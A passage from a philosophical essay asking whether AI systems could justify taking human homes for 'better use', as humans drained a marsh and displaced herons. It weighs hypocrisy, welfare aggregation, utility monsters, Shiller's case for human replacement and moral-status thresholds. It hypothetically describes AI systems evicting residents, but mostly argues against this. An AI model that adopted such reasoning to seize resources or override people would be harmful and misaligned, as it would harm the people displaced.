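Philosophers of blame have developed a stronger version of the reply, which accepts that the complaint may be true but disputes the complainer's right to make it. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, imagine that Jeff and Kate have both cheated on the entrance test for American law schools. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she asks who he is to blame her. She admits that she cheated and doesn't defend cheating, but she denies that Jeff has the standing, or right, to blame her for it.

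For Fritz and Miller, a hypocrite about a norm is blameworthy for breaking it, is disposed to blame others but not herself for breaking it, and has no justifiable reason for the difference. They argue that persons are equal under moral norms and that this equality gives each person the right to blame others. By exempting herself, the hypocrite implicitly rejects the equality on which her right depends, and so she forfeits the right. They compare her to a son who disowns his family and returns years later to demand his inheritance. She loses only the right to blame people for breaking that norm, and she regains it once she is as ready to blame herself as she is to blame others.

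Macalester Bell, their main opponent, objects that blame can also be mean, petty or arrogant, yet nobody thinks an arrogant critic has lost the right to criticise. Fritz and Miller answer that an arrogant critic may still hold herself to the rule she applies to others. Bell adds that people can learn from a corrupt critic as well as from a pure one. Fritz and Miller reply that blame can be useful even when the critic has no right to blame. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends this kind of account against three further challenges.

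Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, explains lost standing differently, as a lack of commitment to the values that the blamer invokes. He also answers a sceptic who thinks the hypocrite's only fault is failing to blame himself. Todd imagines a colleague who never answers emails on time and never reproaches himself for it. The colleague is already annoying, but he becomes more annoying when he complains about someone else's late reply, so Todd concludes that the complaint itself is objectionable. The example shows that people feel extra irritation. It is weaker evidence that the colleague has lost the right to complain, since a reproach from someone who is already annoying would irritate people anyway.

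There is also a practical reason for caution. In *Hypocrisy in Politics*, O'Brien and Whelan call the charge of hypocrisy "damning and ubiquitous" and note that people use it to deny others the standing to speak. AI systems that wanted the land would have an obvious motive to do the same.

If the systems relied on Fritz and Miller, they could call a resident a hypocrite about displacement only if she was blameworthy for it, which requires that displacing the herons was wrong. To make the charge in earnest, they must therefore accept a norm against displacing others for better use, and clearing the houses would break that norm. They could instead charge her with breaking her own standards, but she hasn't broken them if she believes that persons have a protection that herons lack. If her belief is also correct, she has a justifiable reason for judging the two cases differently and is not a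 hypocrite on this account.

The systems could also reply "you're involved in it yourself". The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Todd quotes at length, distinguished this reply from "look who's talking". It applies when the critic shares responsibility for the act she condemns. Humans build AI systems and decide what to train them for. An engineer who had trained the systems to seize whatever they could use best would be badly placed to reproach them for doing so. Cohen held that such replies leave third parties free to criticise. In his example, a Nazi officer cannot condemn a subordinate for obeying the officer's orders, but other people can. Similarly, the engineer's neighbours, who had no part in the training, could still condemn the systems.

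### Whether a hypocrite can lose her home

Even if one resident is a hypocrite about displacement and has no right to reproach the systems, the systems still have the reasons against evicting her that they had before she complained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame makes this point in discussing Ori Herstein, who thinks that a hypocrite's demand is valid but that its target may ignore it. A wrongdoer already has reasons to stop before anyone blames him. Blame adds another, and he loses only that one if he may ignore the demand.

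Fritz and Miller's argument relies on a general principle that anyone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits that right, unless it is inalienable. They base both the right to blame and the right to expect others not to harm one unjustly on the equality of persons, so a hostile reader could infer that a hypocrite forfeits both. Fritz and Miller do count some rights as inalienable, such as the right to respect as a moral agent, but they don't say whether the right to stay in one's home is among them.

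The simpler reason the inference fails is that the hypocrite has exempted herself only from blame. She may lose the right to blame others, but she hasn't said or implied that people may take each other's homes. Similarly, the son who disowned his family loses his inheritance, but his parents still may not beat him when he asks for it.

People can lose more through wrongdoing than through hypocrisy. Someone who attacks another person can lose his right not to be struck, and courts imprison thieves. If draining the marsh was a serious wrong, the systems might describe evicting those responsible as defence or punishment. The appeal to defence would fail, because putting processors on the site would not help the herons.

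Hegel wrote that the criminal lays down a law for himself, but he was writing about punishment, which he distinguished from revenge. He thought that revenge, as the act of a particular will, "becomes a new transgression" and passes from one generation to the next, so justice must be free of private interest. AI systems that evicted the residents and kept the land would have a large private interest in the verdict. They would have a better case if they restored the marsh, but then they would be acting for the herons, and the value of computing would be irrelevant.

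### Who the charge applies to

Two generations after the draining, many of the residents had no part in it, and some are grandchildren of people who objected. On Fritz and Miller's account, a newborn cannot be a hypocrite, because she has done nothing blameworthy and blames nobody. Nor can a resident who thinks the draining was wrong and would blame herself for taking part in anything similar.

Some peoples have lost their homes to forest clearing. Grouping them with the people who cleared the land would hold victims responsible for what others did to them. Pendrill and colleagues estimate that demand within the producing countries drives about three-quarters of the expansion of farming into tropical forests. Importers are therefore responsible for only part of it, but in the producing countries, the people who eat beef and the forest peoples are mostly different people.

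The systems might direct the charge at humanity as a whole, but no body decides on humanity's behalf whether to clear a forest, and none was in a position to refuse. Groups can certainly do wrong. The council, for example, voted to give an order and could have voted the other way. States can arguably lose the standing to blame as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a debate about whether a state may blame poor offenders if it is partly responsible for the social conditions behind their crimes. Humanity's treatment of animals, by contrast, is the combined result of countless separate decisions, many of them opposed, as when a ranger guards a forest that a rancher wants to burn.

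Even when a group is responsible for a wrong, its guilt doesn't automatically pass to each member. If a company poisons a river, the person who cleans its offices isn't guilty of the poisoning. But members sometimes have to help repair the harm, as when taxpayers help fund reparations for wrongs their states committed before they were born. The girl who grew up on the drained land may owe something for the same reason, but she would owe it to the herons, perhaps in the form of a restored wetland elsewhere, and the AI systems have no right to claim it for themselves.

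A last version of the reply is that people who have displaced nobody would have done the same with the same power. Anderson, Aikin and Casey, in *You Would Sing Another Tune*, call this a subjunctive tu quoque, an appeal to what someone would do under different conditions. They argue that it is sometimes relevant, though people usually treat it as a fallacy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Gary Watson's reflection on a murderer with a terrible childhood: "I too am a potential sinner". If a forest people had had excavators, they might have cleared the forest themselves. That could be a reason for them to judge others more gently, but it cannot be a reason to take their land. Nearly everyone would have done something terrible in other circumstances, so the same reasoning would justify taking almost anyone's home.

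The councillor who sincerely accepts the better-use principle is not a hypocrite if she admits that the systems may take her house, but her admission doesn't make it permissible for them to take it. Enslaving a slaveholder would wrong him even if he believed that the strong may own the weak. She also hasn't consented to the eviction, because she accepts only that the systems don't need her consent. Her neighbours haven't accepted even that. To justify clearing the whole street, the systems would have to show that the better-use principle is true.

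## What "better" means when welfare is added up

To judge whether the better-use principle is true, we need to know what makes one use of land better than another. The most developed answer is that the better use produces more total welfare, where welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. On this view, we add up the welfare of every being the land would support under each use and choose the use with the larger total. The herons count for more under this standard than under Locke's market prices, because the total includes their happiness.

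### One valley, cleared twice

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten thousand birds live in a valley, and each has one unit of welfare a year. Two thousand people could live there instead, with 100 units each a year. Later, a million AI minds could use the same valley, also with 100 units each a year. Suppose that displacement harms each bird by 50 units and each person by 10,000, which equals a century of a person's welfare.

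| Users of the valley | Number | Welfare each per year | Total over 100 years | Harm to those they displace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 10,000 | 1 | 1 million | none |
| People | 2,000 | 100 | 20 million | 0.5 million |
| AI minds | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 million | 20 million |

Displacement raises total welfare if *W*(new) − *H* > *W*(old), where *W*(new) is the newcomers' welfare over the century, *H* is the harm of clearing, and *W*(old) is the welfare the present users would have had by staying. When people replace birds, the left side is 19.5 million and the right side is 1 million. When AI minds replace people, the left side is 9,980 million and the right side is 20 million. Someone who approves of the first clearing because of this inequality must approve of the second, unless she disputes the numbers. A greater harm from eviction would change the second result only if each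 person suffered a harm equal to nearly 50,000 years of ordinary happiness.

No AI mind in the example is happier than a person. The minds win because the valley can hold so many of them.

A strict utilitarian would also consider other sites. If the minds could run equally well in a desert, clearing the valley would harm its residents without adding any benefit. But this protects the residents only until the desert is full, because using the valley as well would then add another million minds.

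### Nozick's utility monster

The best-known objection to adding up welfare in this way comes from Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines "utility monsters", which gain far more from any sacrifice of others than the others lose. Utilitarians seem committed to sacrificing everyone to these monsters, since each sacrifice raises total welfare, and Nozick finds this unacceptable.

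Nozick then considers a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people may sacrifice animals if the total benefit exceeds the loss, but side constraints protect humans from being sacrificed this way. He thinks this protects animals too little. He suggests that people may be "utility devourers" with respect to animals, always gaining much more from a sacrifice than the animal loses. The rule would then let people sacrifice animals almost every time. In the invented valley, people gain 20 units for every unit of happiness the birds would have had.

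The position is still consistent, but its protection of the houses rests on whatever feature of persons supports side constraints, not on the total-welfare standard.

In *Humans are utility monsters*, Phil Goetz argues that people have always accepted utility monsters in practice, because humans are utility monsters themselves. He writes that when people consider a new hydroelectric dam, nobody adds up the losses to the squirrels in the valley it would flood. This describes human conduct well, but it suggests that people don't judge dams by total welfare. A utilitarian would have to count the squirrels' losses before deciding, and might still find the dam worth building.

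Using average welfare instead of the total protects the residents only slightly. People and AI minds have the same average welfare in the example, so the second clearing would leave the average unchanged. But if each mind had 101 units a year instead of 100, the clearing would raise the average too. Nozick also points out that maximizing the average would allow one person to kill everyone else if this made him ecstatic enough.

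### Why digital minds might gain more from resources

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that AI could turn the utility monster into a practical problem. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. This differs from having higher moral status, which would make the same amount of welfare count for more. They describe nine ways in which digital minds could outdo humans, several of which need no breakthrough in happiness.

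Digital minds could copy themselves as fast as new hardware became available, so their population could grow as much in years as a human population would in centuries. They might also need less energy. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

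Their argument about pleasure starts from evolution. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating can improve them as much in the same time. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Boredom and satiety also limit how long pleasure lasts. Engineers would not have to build these limits into a digital mind, and might give it pleasures as intense as the worst human agony.

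Some philosophers hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. On this view, a designer could produce welfare very easily, for example by making a mind that strongly wants at least fourteen stars to exist. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some versions of the view exclude unreasonable wishes, and this one would probably be excluded. They also see a difficulty in giving minds superhumanly strong preferences. Multiplying all the numbers in a being's utility function by a thousand changes none of its choices, so we cannot tell from its choices alone that it wants something a thousand times as much as a human does.

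Total welfare also depends on the size of the minds. If welfare rises more slowly than the cost of building a bigger mind, a fixed budget produces the most welfare when spent on vast numbers of tiny minds, whereas if welfare rises faster than cost, a few giant minds are best. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relation between cost and welfare happened to change near the human scale, which Shulman and Bostrom consider a somewhat unlikely coincidence.

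*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* defines a super-beneficiary as an individual that is better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being, but then offers the likely number of digital minds as evidence that such beings will exist. David Mathers objects to this in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, because a large population of ordinary minds contains no super-beneficiaries. He is right about the definition, but the confusion makes little difference to a dispute over land, where the combined welfare of a million ordinary minds can outweigh that of a town.

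Experts have given reasons to doubt that individual super-beneficiaries will arrive soon. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked participants how much of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity. Participants' reasons for doubt included that such minds would require breakthroughs and that nobody would have a commercial reason to build them.

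If super-beneficiaries existed, Shulman and Bostrom say, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They recommend a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. By the utilitarian's measure, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it over 90 percent as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world much richer. The residents of the valley might well keep their homes under such a deal. But a strict maximizer would still want the last 0.01 percent, so the deal would depend on the parties' moral uncertainty or on bargaining between them.

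People who reject utilitarianism could face a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a state pays a basic income to everyone, including digital minds. If digital minds multiply quickly, equal payments soon fall below what a human needs to live. If the state instead spends its money to sustain as much life as possible, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind before it funds a day for a human. Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying digital minds could be fair, because humans would surely accept limits on births if they could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor.

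### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, carries the comparison of welfare through to human extinction. His argument has these steps.

1. Humans will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to make these minds without human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
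3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist. He calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial creatures with much better lives.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in relative comfort, so the cost to existing people would be low.
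6. Humans should therefore engineer their own extinction and devote their resources to artificial successors.

The moral case depends mostly on the third step. Shiller supports it by comparing it with a more widely accepted principle, that a generation should not make the future far worse for a small gain of its own. Wrecking the climate for profit seems wrong, even though it would change which people come to exist, so that the people living in the damaged world would never have existed otherwise. Since it would not make those people worse off than they would have been, Shiller infers that it is wrong because it means choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, declining to create a much better future looks wrong for the same reason.

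He attaches conditions that the better-use principle lacks. He rejects forcing extinction on existing people, and he allows that people may have a right to natural children. He concludes that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species, but leaves open whether it is an obligation. His argument therefore doesn't support the AI systems that clear the houses, because they act without the residents' consent and leave them much worse off.

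In a footnote, Shiller considers a stronger claim, that humans should also eradicate all animal life and give its resources to artificial creatures, and describes it as about equally plausible. Elsewhere he allows that humanity might keep a token number of people in small communities for diversity, much as conservationists maintain populations of rare animals.

One objection draws on Nozick's example of a couple who have an extra child in order to eat it at age three. They argue that three years of life are better than none. Nozick answers that once a person exists, she has claims, even against people who created her in order to violate those claims. By the same reasoning, the residents have claims that a larger population of newcomers doesn't cancel. Shiller can largely accept this, since he wants humanity to fade out without force. The council would find it harder to accept, because Nozick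 adds that animals may also have claims once they exist, though perhaps weaker ones, and the herons existed when the council drained the marsh.

A different objection comes from person-affecting views, which hold that morality is about making people happy and gives no reason to create more happy people. If the AI minds don't exist yet, failing to create them wrongs nobody, and creating them at humans' expense would be wrong. This gives humans a good reason to be careful about what they build. But the objection no longer helps humans once the minds exist, because those minds then have interests like anyone else's. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that a strict person-affecting view gives no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Most people would reject the strict view for that reason, though a weaker version could give existing people some extra weight.

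One can also doubt that AI systems have welfare at all. If they don't, a welfare argument for the first step in the valley gives no support to the second. Shiller considers this doubt very reasonable, especially if it is that nobody could ever know whether an artificial mind is conscious. He warns that it is a precarious basis for rejecting his conclusion, since better theories of mind might remove it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility that digital minds could lack many conscious experiences but have strong desires, which would count as welfare on some theories.

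If people weigh outcomes by their probability, doubt about whether the AI minds have welfare must also be strong to save the houses. With the numbers above, even a 1 percent chance that they have welfare gives an expected total of 100 million units, against the 40 million that the residents would lose in harm and future happiness. Keeping the houses gives the higher expected total only if the chance is below 1 in 250. Many people would refuse to clear a town for a 1 percent chance, but their reason would have to be something other than expected total welfare.

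### Whether losing habitat spares animals suffering

The example assumed that the birds' lives are good on balance. Some writers believe that many or most wild animals have lives so bad that it would have been better for them never to have existed. If they are right, clearing habitat such as the marsh may prevent more suffering than it causes, whereas evicting happy people from a town would not.

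The main argument rests on high infant mortality. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, distinguishes animals that carefully raise a few young from those that produce enormous numbers and invest little in each. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs. In a stable population, only about two of a female's offspring reach adulthood, so nearly all die early, often by starving or being eaten. Some die before they can feel anything, but Horta thinks the rest have little time for pleasure before a painful death. Since most animals reproduce this way, he concludes that suffering greatly outweighs happiness in nature.

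He illustrates this with Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. He assumes a million adults, each laying two million eggs, and gives each egg a one-in-ten chance of becoming a young fish and each young fish a one-in-ten chance of being sentient. If the sentient ones suffer for ten seconds before dying, the total is 200 billion seconds of suffering, or more than 6,300 years, each time the cod breed.

Horta's calculation omits the adults. A million adult cod together live a million years every year. If they also have a one-in-ten chance of being sentient, that is an expected 100,000 years of experience, about 16 times as long as the suffering Horta counts. If the adults' lives are pleasant, the young would have to suffer about 16 times as intensely as the adults enjoy themselves for the suffering to outweigh the enjoyment. But Horta calls his assumptions extremely conservative, and if dying takes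 three minutes instead of ten seconds, the two totals are roughly equal at the same intensity. So the result depends on how long fish take to die and how bad it feels, and his example doesn't establish either.

Tomasik (2016), in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, argues that people should generally encourage habitat loss, the conclusion that most favours the council. He admits that burning a rainforest or building over a swamp usually causes severe suffering at the time, but he expects the smaller animal population to mean less suffering for decades afterwards. He later added that the amount of plant growth matters more than habitat, because plants feed animals. Irrigating a desert for cattle, for example, may destroy a habitat yet increase the number of small animals. His argument therefore supports paving a marsh more strongly than it supports many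 farms.

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point more cautiously. If wild animals' lives are worse than nothing on average, which he finds plausible but uncertain, then human expansion has been good from the animals' own perspective, a conclusion he calls "dizzying". *Editing wild animals is underexplored in What We Owe the Future* quotes this passage and an interview in which he says he would be wary of "just paving over the jungle" on such weak evidence. *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* is much bolder. It estimates that human activity has probably reduced the number of living insects by quadrillions, and it treats wild animal suffering as the worst thing in the world.

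Believing that wild lives are bad doesn't by itself commit anyone to clearing habitat. Horta doesn't call for that, and instead wants people to feed animals in hard winters, treat their diseases and study how to help them on a larger scale.

### Doubts about the balance of suffering

Tomasik relies partly on a 1995 paper by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which used a mathematical model of evolution to argue that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), Groff and Ng found an error in that model. The corrected model doesn't show which of the two predominates. They also found that a higher rate of failure to reproduce can raise or lower average welfare, depending on other features of a species. In *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019), Groff notes that writers often cite several sources for the claim that suffering dominates,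 all of which cite Ng's original paper. The correction removes what looked like independent mathematical support for that claim, but it doesn't show that wild animals are happy or affect Horta's point about early deaths.

In *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, the philosopher Michael Plant criticizes Tomasik's reasoning. Tomasik describes a zebra that takes six minutes to die in a lion's jaws. A zebra can live 25 years, so if the rest of its life is pleasant, each minute of dying would have to be about 2.19 million times as bad as an average minute is good to outweigh it. Plant also complains that Tomasik uses large animals to arouse sympathy but relies on small ones for the numbers, although insects may feel much less than zebras or nothing at all. The zebra calculation has little bearing on a tadpole that dies within days of hatching.

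Tomasik replied that there is no objective fact about how the intensity of a pleasure compares with that of a pain, so people must partly choose how to weigh them. Plant answered that, if so, Tomasik can claim that nature contains more suffering than happiness only on his own weighting, which is a weak basis for deciding to clear a forest.

### Turning the argument on humans

Plant imagines aliens who notice that humans are often ill, hungry, bored, stuck in traffic or grieving, and conclude that human lives contain more suffering than happiness. He considers this an obvious mistake that comes from looking at only part of human life. AI systems could make the same mistake about the residents and call the eviction a mercy. *Why we need to resist the idea of net negative lives* remarks ironically that by this kind of reasoning humans would be among the unluckiest species, because they so often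 fall in love and are disappointed.

The argument from infant mortality is harder to apply to humans, who have few children and can usually keep them alive. The residents can also say whether they want to go on living, which is better evidence than an observer's guess about their moods. And if some residents are miserable, the AI systems could help them. *Editing wild animals is underexplored in What We Owe the Future* makes this point about towns suffering from war or disease, where the decent response is to treat the disease rather than reduce the population. Tomasik doubts that people could ever do the same for wild animals, because there are far too many fish and insects to care for. But two thousand residents would hardly be too many for AI systems powerful enough to take over their town.

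The protection is weaker for people who give suffering much more weight than happiness. Tomasik appeals to the common belief that it is bad to create a miserable being but not bad to fail to create a happy one. Every human generation includes some miserable lives. If those lives count against creating the next generation and the happy ones don't count in favour of it, humans have a reason to stop having children even where nearly all of them flourish. This reasoning doesn't justify killing or evicting anyone already alive, but AI systems that accepted it could favour a gradual human extinction like the one Shiller describes.

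Suppose wild lives are bad and human lives are good. Someone who approved of draining the marsh only to spare the frogs and herons suffering could then condemn clearing the houses without contradiction. But the council drained the marsh for housing, not to spare the animals. Anyone who judges land use by total welfare must still let the AI minds have the valley, because making the birds' total negative doesn't affect the comparison between 20 million units and 9,980 million.

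## Whether any being could rank above a person

Few people who approve of draining the marsh would let a million contented newcomers evict two thousand residents. They will weigh gains against losses when the losers are herons, but not when the losers are persons, meaning, roughly, beings who can reason about what to do and answer to others for it. This distinction is the most common reply to the consistency argument's third premise. The better-use principle may not mention species, but its defenders can limit it to land that non-persons occupy. It then wouldn't justify taking the residents' houses, provided that no being ranks above persons in the way that persons supposedly rank above herons.

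### One rule for animals and another for people

The best-known version of this reply is Nozick's "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which reserves side constraints for humans. He argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that because nothing limits what people may do to a stone, and strict limits apply to what they may do to a person, one would expect some beings to fall in between. Utilitarians treat happiness as the only thing that matters and individuals as interchangeable, so a new happy creature makes up for the loss of an old one. This seems false of persons, but if it is true of herons, adding up welfare is the right way to treat them.

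Nozick nonetheless calls the position "too minimal". He asks whether someone may cause one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. The position forbids this, which seems too strict. It also seems to allow people to kill animals painlessly, or to breed contented animal slaves, as long as total happiness doesn't fall. He concludes that "even for animals, utilitarianism won't do as the whole story", but doesn't work out what should be added.

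Wendler (2021), in *A Test of 'Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People'*, applies the slogan to medical research on animals. He asks whether the welfare trade-offs it permits really are permissible, and concludes that at least some side constraints protect sentient animals. An invented case shows how such a trade-off can go wrong. Suppose an experiment causes one monkey a month of agony and yields a pill that spares a hundred million people one minute of mild headache each. The headaches outweigh the agony unless a minute of agony is more than about 2,300 times as bad as a minute of headache, but many people would condemn the experiment without calculating this.

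Philosophers often assume that the slogan at least captures common opinion. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola 2022) reports experiments that count against this. In one, 918 participants considered killing ten healthy individuals to develop a vaccine that would save a hundred others of the same species. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), the average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs. 65 percent said that no number of lives saved could justify killing ten humans, but 25 percent said the same of pigs and 39 percent of squirrels.

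Most participants in these experiments would still sacrifice a few animals to save many. In a version that allowed only yes or no answers, 80 percent thought it right to kill ten pigs to save a hundred pigs, compared with 51 percent for humans. A further experiment measured participants' reluctance to harm the few separately from their wish to save the many. The wish was about equally strong for animals and humans, but the reluctance was much weaker for animals. Kahane and Caviola conclude that people believe in side constraints for animals too, but weaker ones. They add that surveys can't show whether a moral view is true.

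If even a weak side constraint protects the herons, the council can justify displacing them only if the gain is much larger than their loss. Homes for several hundred families might qualify where a golf course would not. This makes the better-use principle harder to satisfy when animals are displaced, but it doesn't settle whether AI systems could ever apply the principle to people.

### Humans in the middle of a hierarchy

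Nozick raises the question of whether any being could rank above a person by imagining a scale with three statuses. Nobody may sacrifice a being with status 1 for any other being. Others may sacrifice a being with status 2 only for beings higher on the scale, and a being with status 3 for beings at its own level as well. People usually give animals status 3 and assume that humans have status 1, which leaves status 2 empty. Nozick suggests that humans may belong in status 2.

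The two theories give these verdicts on sacrificing a person.

| Who would benefit | If humans have status 1 | If humans have status 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Herons | Wrong | Wrong |
| Other people | Wrong | Wrong |
| Beings higher than humans | Wrong | Permissible |

The theories disagree only in the last row, and nobody has yet faced a case of that kind. Whenever someone has proposed to sacrifice a person, the intended beneficiaries have been other people or animals. (Nozick mentions religious views on which God may sacrifice people for his own purposes.) People's moral judgements about actual cases therefore fit both theories equally well. A woman who has always been the oldest in her village is in a similar position. People give her the best chair, but until someone older moves in, she can't tell whether they do so because she is old or because she is the oldest.

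The residents can't show that the ban on sacrificing a person is absolute by appealing to how certain they feel about it. Their certainty comes from a world without higher beings, so they would feel the same if the ban had an exception for such beings that had never come up. The AI systems can't appeal to past cases to show that there is an exception, since those cases fit an absolute ban just as well.

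Nozick also imagines visitors from another planet who pass in childhood through every stage of moral development that psychologists have found in humans, and then through fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to humans, but they say that at the last one they can see that it is permissible to sacrifice humans for the visitors' benefit. Nozick points out that later stages may be worse than earlier ones, since people also pass through all the earlier stages before reaching senility. If the visitors were right, the rules for how humans treat one another might also change. For example, a mayor who could never seize a family's house for the neighbours might be allowed to seize it for the visitors.

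### Absolute level and relative distance

A hierarchy of beings threatens humans only if a being's protection depends on its rank relative to others. Bernard Williams questions this assumption in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay that mostly defends loyalty to one's own species. He takes Nozick to be arguing that if humans may eat animals because animals are less intelligent, then visitors who exceed human intelligence by the same margin may eat humans. Williams replies that a meat-eater may base her view on how much animals understand in absolute terms, rather than on how far they fall below humans.

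Suppose, for illustration, that a being's level of understanding, *u*, is 5 for a heron, 100 for an adult human and 1,000 for an AI system. Two different rules could explain why the council may drain the marsh.

- Distance rule: *A* may displace *B* for better use if *u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*) is at least 90.
- Level rule: *A* may displace *B* for better use if *u*(*B*) is below 50.

Both rules let the council displace the herons, because the gap is 95 and the herons score only 5. The distance rule also lets the AI systems displace the residents, because that gap is 900. The level rule doesn't, because the residents score 100. The level rule doesn't depend on the newcomer's score, so the residents would be just as safe from a system that scored a million. Someone who accepts the level rule can approve of the draining and condemn the clearing on a single principle that doesn't mention species.

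Williams raises this only as a possibility, in a parenthesis, and doesn't explain what the required level of understanding would include. Without that explanation, the line at 50 looks self-serving. The systems could propose a line at 500 that protects them and excludes the residents. The council's defender needs to justify starting protection at 50 by a standard that the residents fully meet.

Nozick asks what it is about people that limits how others may treat them, and finds the usual candidates, such as a high IQ, insufficient by themselves. He tentatively proposes the ability to shape one's life according to an overall plan, which he thinks lets a life have meaning. A couple facing eviction may have moved to their house to be near a sick parent and may intend to stay until their children leave school. Herons return to a marsh each spring, but presumably not as part of a plan for their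 lives. An AI system might make far better plans than the couple, but they would still have their own, and the eviction would still wreck it.

Nozick admits this leaves a gap. If meaningful lives matter, someone could propose maximizing the total amount of meaning in the world, and the systems could then claim the site because their plans are more meaningful. To block this, the residents' ability to plan must limit what others may do to them, and not merely be something valuable that others could produce more of.

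### Buchanan's single threshold

Philosophers have examined the idea of higher beings most closely in a debate about enhancing humans. Drugs, gene editing or brain implants might one day make some people far more intelligent than anyone now alive. Some philosophers have asked whether such people could become post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons. The arguments mostly concern mental capacities, so they apply equally to AI systems that have those capacities.

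Many philosophers call the highest moral status "full moral status", and the word "full" suggests that nothing could have more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the main component of full moral status is a very stringent presumption against interfering with a being, for instance by destroying it or experimenting on it.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan defends a threshold view, on which all beings above a certain level of capacity have equal moral status. His threshold is the capacity for practical reason, which lets people hold one another accountable. He calls the claim that all persons have the same status the moral equality assumption. People already accept that, among humans, a skilled negotiator has no more right to her house than a muddled neighbour has to his. On Buchanan's view, giving a sheep a human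 mind would raise its status, but making a human ten times better at reasoning would produce an enhanced person with the same status as before.

In a later reply to a critic, Buchanan explains why having the capacity to respond to reasons matters more than its degree. Others must reason with someone who has it instead of handling her like an object, may coerce her only under certain conditions, and can hold her responsible for what she does. Buchanan finds it hard to see how a greater degree of the capacity could have moral consequences as important as these. Unlike the herons, the residents can listen to the AI systems' proposal for the site and turn it down, however well the systems argue.

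Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think AI systems may soon match or surpass humans in conscious deliberation. Such systems would count as persons on Buchanan's view. The residents would owe them the protections that persons owe one another, and couldn't, for example, delete them to free up a power line. But the systems would owe the residents the same protections, even if they deliberated far better.

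### Room for a second threshold

Buchanan's critic David DeGrazia argues that enhancement could produce beings so superior to present humans that the term "post-person" would fit them. If one threshold separates animals from persons, there could be a second one higher up. Buchanan replies that if DeGrazia keeps thresholds, he must say where the second one lies, which he hasn't done. If he gives them up, Buchanan argues, status rises with every increase in capacity, and there are indefinitely many statuses, including different ones for different humans.

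DeGrazia tentatively prefers a model on which all sentient beings have the same moral status. On this model, people should usually save a human before a dog because the human has more to lose, not because humans rank higher. No AI system could then outrank a human. Thomas Douglas objects that this would be little comfort to humans, since greatly enhanced beings would probably have more and stronger interests, and others would therefore owe them more. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries are an example of such beings. Douglas also warns that humans have a selfish motive for preferring a theory on which nothing outranks them, and that this preference is not evidence for the theory. The same warning applies to AI systems that prefer a theory on which they come first.

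According to Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Douglas also distinguishes strong thresholds from weak ones. No improvement in capacity changes status above a strong threshold, while above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to the placement test at a Spanish school. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, but only a large improvement moves someone up to the advanced class.

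Weak thresholds offer a way out of Buchanan's dilemma. If the whole range of human ability above the minimum for personhood counts as moderate variation, then all human persons are equal, and beings far outside that range may still rank higher. Human equality therefore supports strong and weak thresholds equally well, just as past cases fit both of Nozick's theories. Weak thresholds allow for post-persons but give no reason to think there are any.

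It is also hard to see what protection a higher status could add if nobody may violate a person's basic rights. Jeff McMahan answers that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people accept that it would be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant if only that would stop the reactor from destroying a nearby town. Sacrificing a person is therefore very hard to justify but not impossible, and sacrificing some other kind of being could be even harder to justify. McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, allows that aliens with much higher psychological capacities than any human might have this stronger protection.

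Suppose that killing one person is justified only if it saves at least 1,000 people, and killing one post-person only if it saves at least 100,000. The post-person ranks higher, but the threshold for killing an ordinary person is still 1,000. On this view, the arrival of higher beings doesn't take away any protection that humans already had.

### Agar's case for a fourth status

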